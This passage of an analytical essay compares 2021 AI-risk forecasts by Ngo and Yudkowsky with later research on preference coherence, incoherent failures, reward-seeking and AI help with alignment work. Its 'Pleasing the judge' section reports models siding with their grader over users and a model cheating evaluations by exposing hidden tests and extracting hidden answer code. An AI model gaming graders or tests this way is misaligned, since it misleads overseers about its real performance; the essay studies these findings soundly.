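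The failures METR described in Mythos 5 also differed from those Ngo had imagined. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and information to focus on. These are errors of judgement, and a better memory might not correct them.

### Weighing outcomes

Yudkowsky made one forecast from expected utility theory. On 14 September 2021, he predicted that a large network able to solve many novel problems would "roughly" allocate its resources according to expected utility.

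Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closest to testing this. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, showed them to language models in pairs and asked which of the two each model preferred. They asked in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers:

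probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, if A's average utility is 1 higher than B's and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

More capable models fitted this description better. They were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the kind of loop in which Soares's trader loses an orange. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a loop. Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models gambles between outcomes. The more capable a model was, the closer its utility for a gamble came to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the results, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers posed the choice as an open question, the largest models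 named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Nobody had trained these models to have consistent preferences, so the trend supports Yudkowsky, but less than it seems to. His forecast was about how a network divides its resources while solving a problem, whereas Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models what they preferred. A model could learn from human writing which answers go together without using consistent preferences to divide its resources.

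Other critics objected to the forced choice. One of the most widely discussed findings was that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries far more than lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated this kind of comparison but allowed a neutral answer, and the apparent ranking of countries largely disappeared.

Their objection bears on Thornley's argument about completeness. If a model has to choose and picks each option half the time, it may be indifferent or have a preferential gap. Researchers cannot tell which without also testing slightly improved options, so the experiment cannot establish that a model's preferences are complete.

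*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, points the other way. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into bias, which recurs on every attempt (as when a thermometer always reads two degrees too high), and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

On every task Hägele and colleagues tried, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments, and in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. In one experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.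 The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The definition of incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance matters a great deal for Yudkowsky's forecast. Suppose a small model has 40 points of error, 30 from bias and 10 from variance, and a larger one has 12 points, six from each. Incoherence rises from 25% to 50%, even though the larger model has less bias and less variance. Variance can also come from lack of skill, as when an archer with shaky arms aims at the same target every time but scatters arrows all around it.

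Even so, Soares's comparison of capable planning to a laser fits poorly with the finding that models in 2026 could complete long tasks while their failures remained scattered. Yudkowsky can answer that the models succeed to the extent that they are coherent, but he had said the same about people, and an argument that fits both results does not predict either. His specific forecast includes the word "roughly", which is loose enough that the evidence so far fits both sides.

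### Pleasing the judge

In terms of the cave example, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely training was to produce the message planner when its makers wanted the route planner. Both knew that training might reward an AI for winning approval rather than for doing good work.

It is hard to test whether a model is trying to please its grader or do what people want, because both aims usually lead to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by teaching models that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another, then observing which side each model took. The models were versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader.

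Since the versions came from the same run, the change is good evidence that this training pushed the model towards its grader's wishes. The result favours Yudkowsky, who had expected the training methods people tried first to produce systems that steer towards something other than what their makers wanted. But it comes from only one run, and safety training might have reduced the effect. A model can also side with its grader without having any goal that outlasts the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would seek power to secure future rewards.

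METR saw similar behavior in tests that did not set up a conflict. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the tests its work had to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. These outputs worked because of their effect on the testing system. METR cautioned that the wording of its prompts may influence how often a model cheats.

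When AI began to write long proofs in 2026, some people worried that it might exploit bugs in the proof checkers instead of proving anything. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he had not seen an agent try to exploit one unless asked to, though people using AI did find several such bugs. He built a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the Lean community used it on Alpöge's code for the Riemann proof. An AI can pass such a checker only by proving the theorem, but most subjects outside mathematics do not allow a checker like this.

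*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for studying why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

As a simplified example, suppose a model makes 1,000 successful attempts at one task, using a trick that works only on that task. Training strengthens that trick 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 different tasks, training strengthens each task's trick only ten times, but it can strengthen a general strategy 1,000 times. Working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy, and so is solving problems honestly and well. These two strategies lead to different answers only where the grader makes mistakes.

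This is close to Yudkowsky's claim of 8 September 2021 that training often finds a general solution before many separate ones. It also identifies when Ngo's position is more likely to hold, since training on a narrow range of tasks should favour general strategies less. Developers have been making training more varied, which moves them away from the systems Ngo hoped for if the framework is right. The framework is only days old, and its prediction still needs to be tested in experiments.

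### The middle range

Ngo and Christiano had hoped for a period when AI would be very useful but not yet catastrophic. Yudkowsky did not expect such a period to last long or to save anyone.

AI has become useful to researchers without causing a catastrophe. It has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, and Newsroom America reports a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That partly answers, for one company at least, Yudkowsky's question to Christiano about what it could mean for AI to make the field twice as productive.

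Yet the systems still cannot replace the researchers. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model, substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be verified. METR thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but was uncertain. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's draft of this assessment, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight than a fully independent one.

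This much supports Ngo and Christiano. It also goes against Yudkowsky's suspicion, voiced in October 2021, that AIs without much general intelligence would get stuck below the village idiot at research. Claude has gone far past that point. Either it did so without much general intelligence, contrary to his suspicion, or it has general intelligence and people have already spent some time working with a general system that did not end the world.

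But Ngo's plan required help with alignment, and there is much less evidence that AI can provide it. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of AI safety work. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. AI was much better at proofs that a computer can check than at proposals that people have to judge, the two kinds of work that Ngo and Yudkowsky had contrasted on the first day.

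Computers can check the results of some alignment research, such as finding inputs that make a network misbehave, which Shah had suggested to Yudkowsky. AI may help a good deal with this work before it can judge whether a whole approach is sound. Yudkowsky objected that such help would not be enough, and no result so far contradicts him.

How long the middle range will last is also still unknown. In the first session Yudkowsky expected less than five years between AGI of roughly human ability and AI that would destroy the world if somebody ran it with more computing power. He did not say how to tell when that period begins. By Epoch's standard for employees, it has not begun. If it began with the gold medals at the Olympiad in July 2025, his five years end in July 2030.
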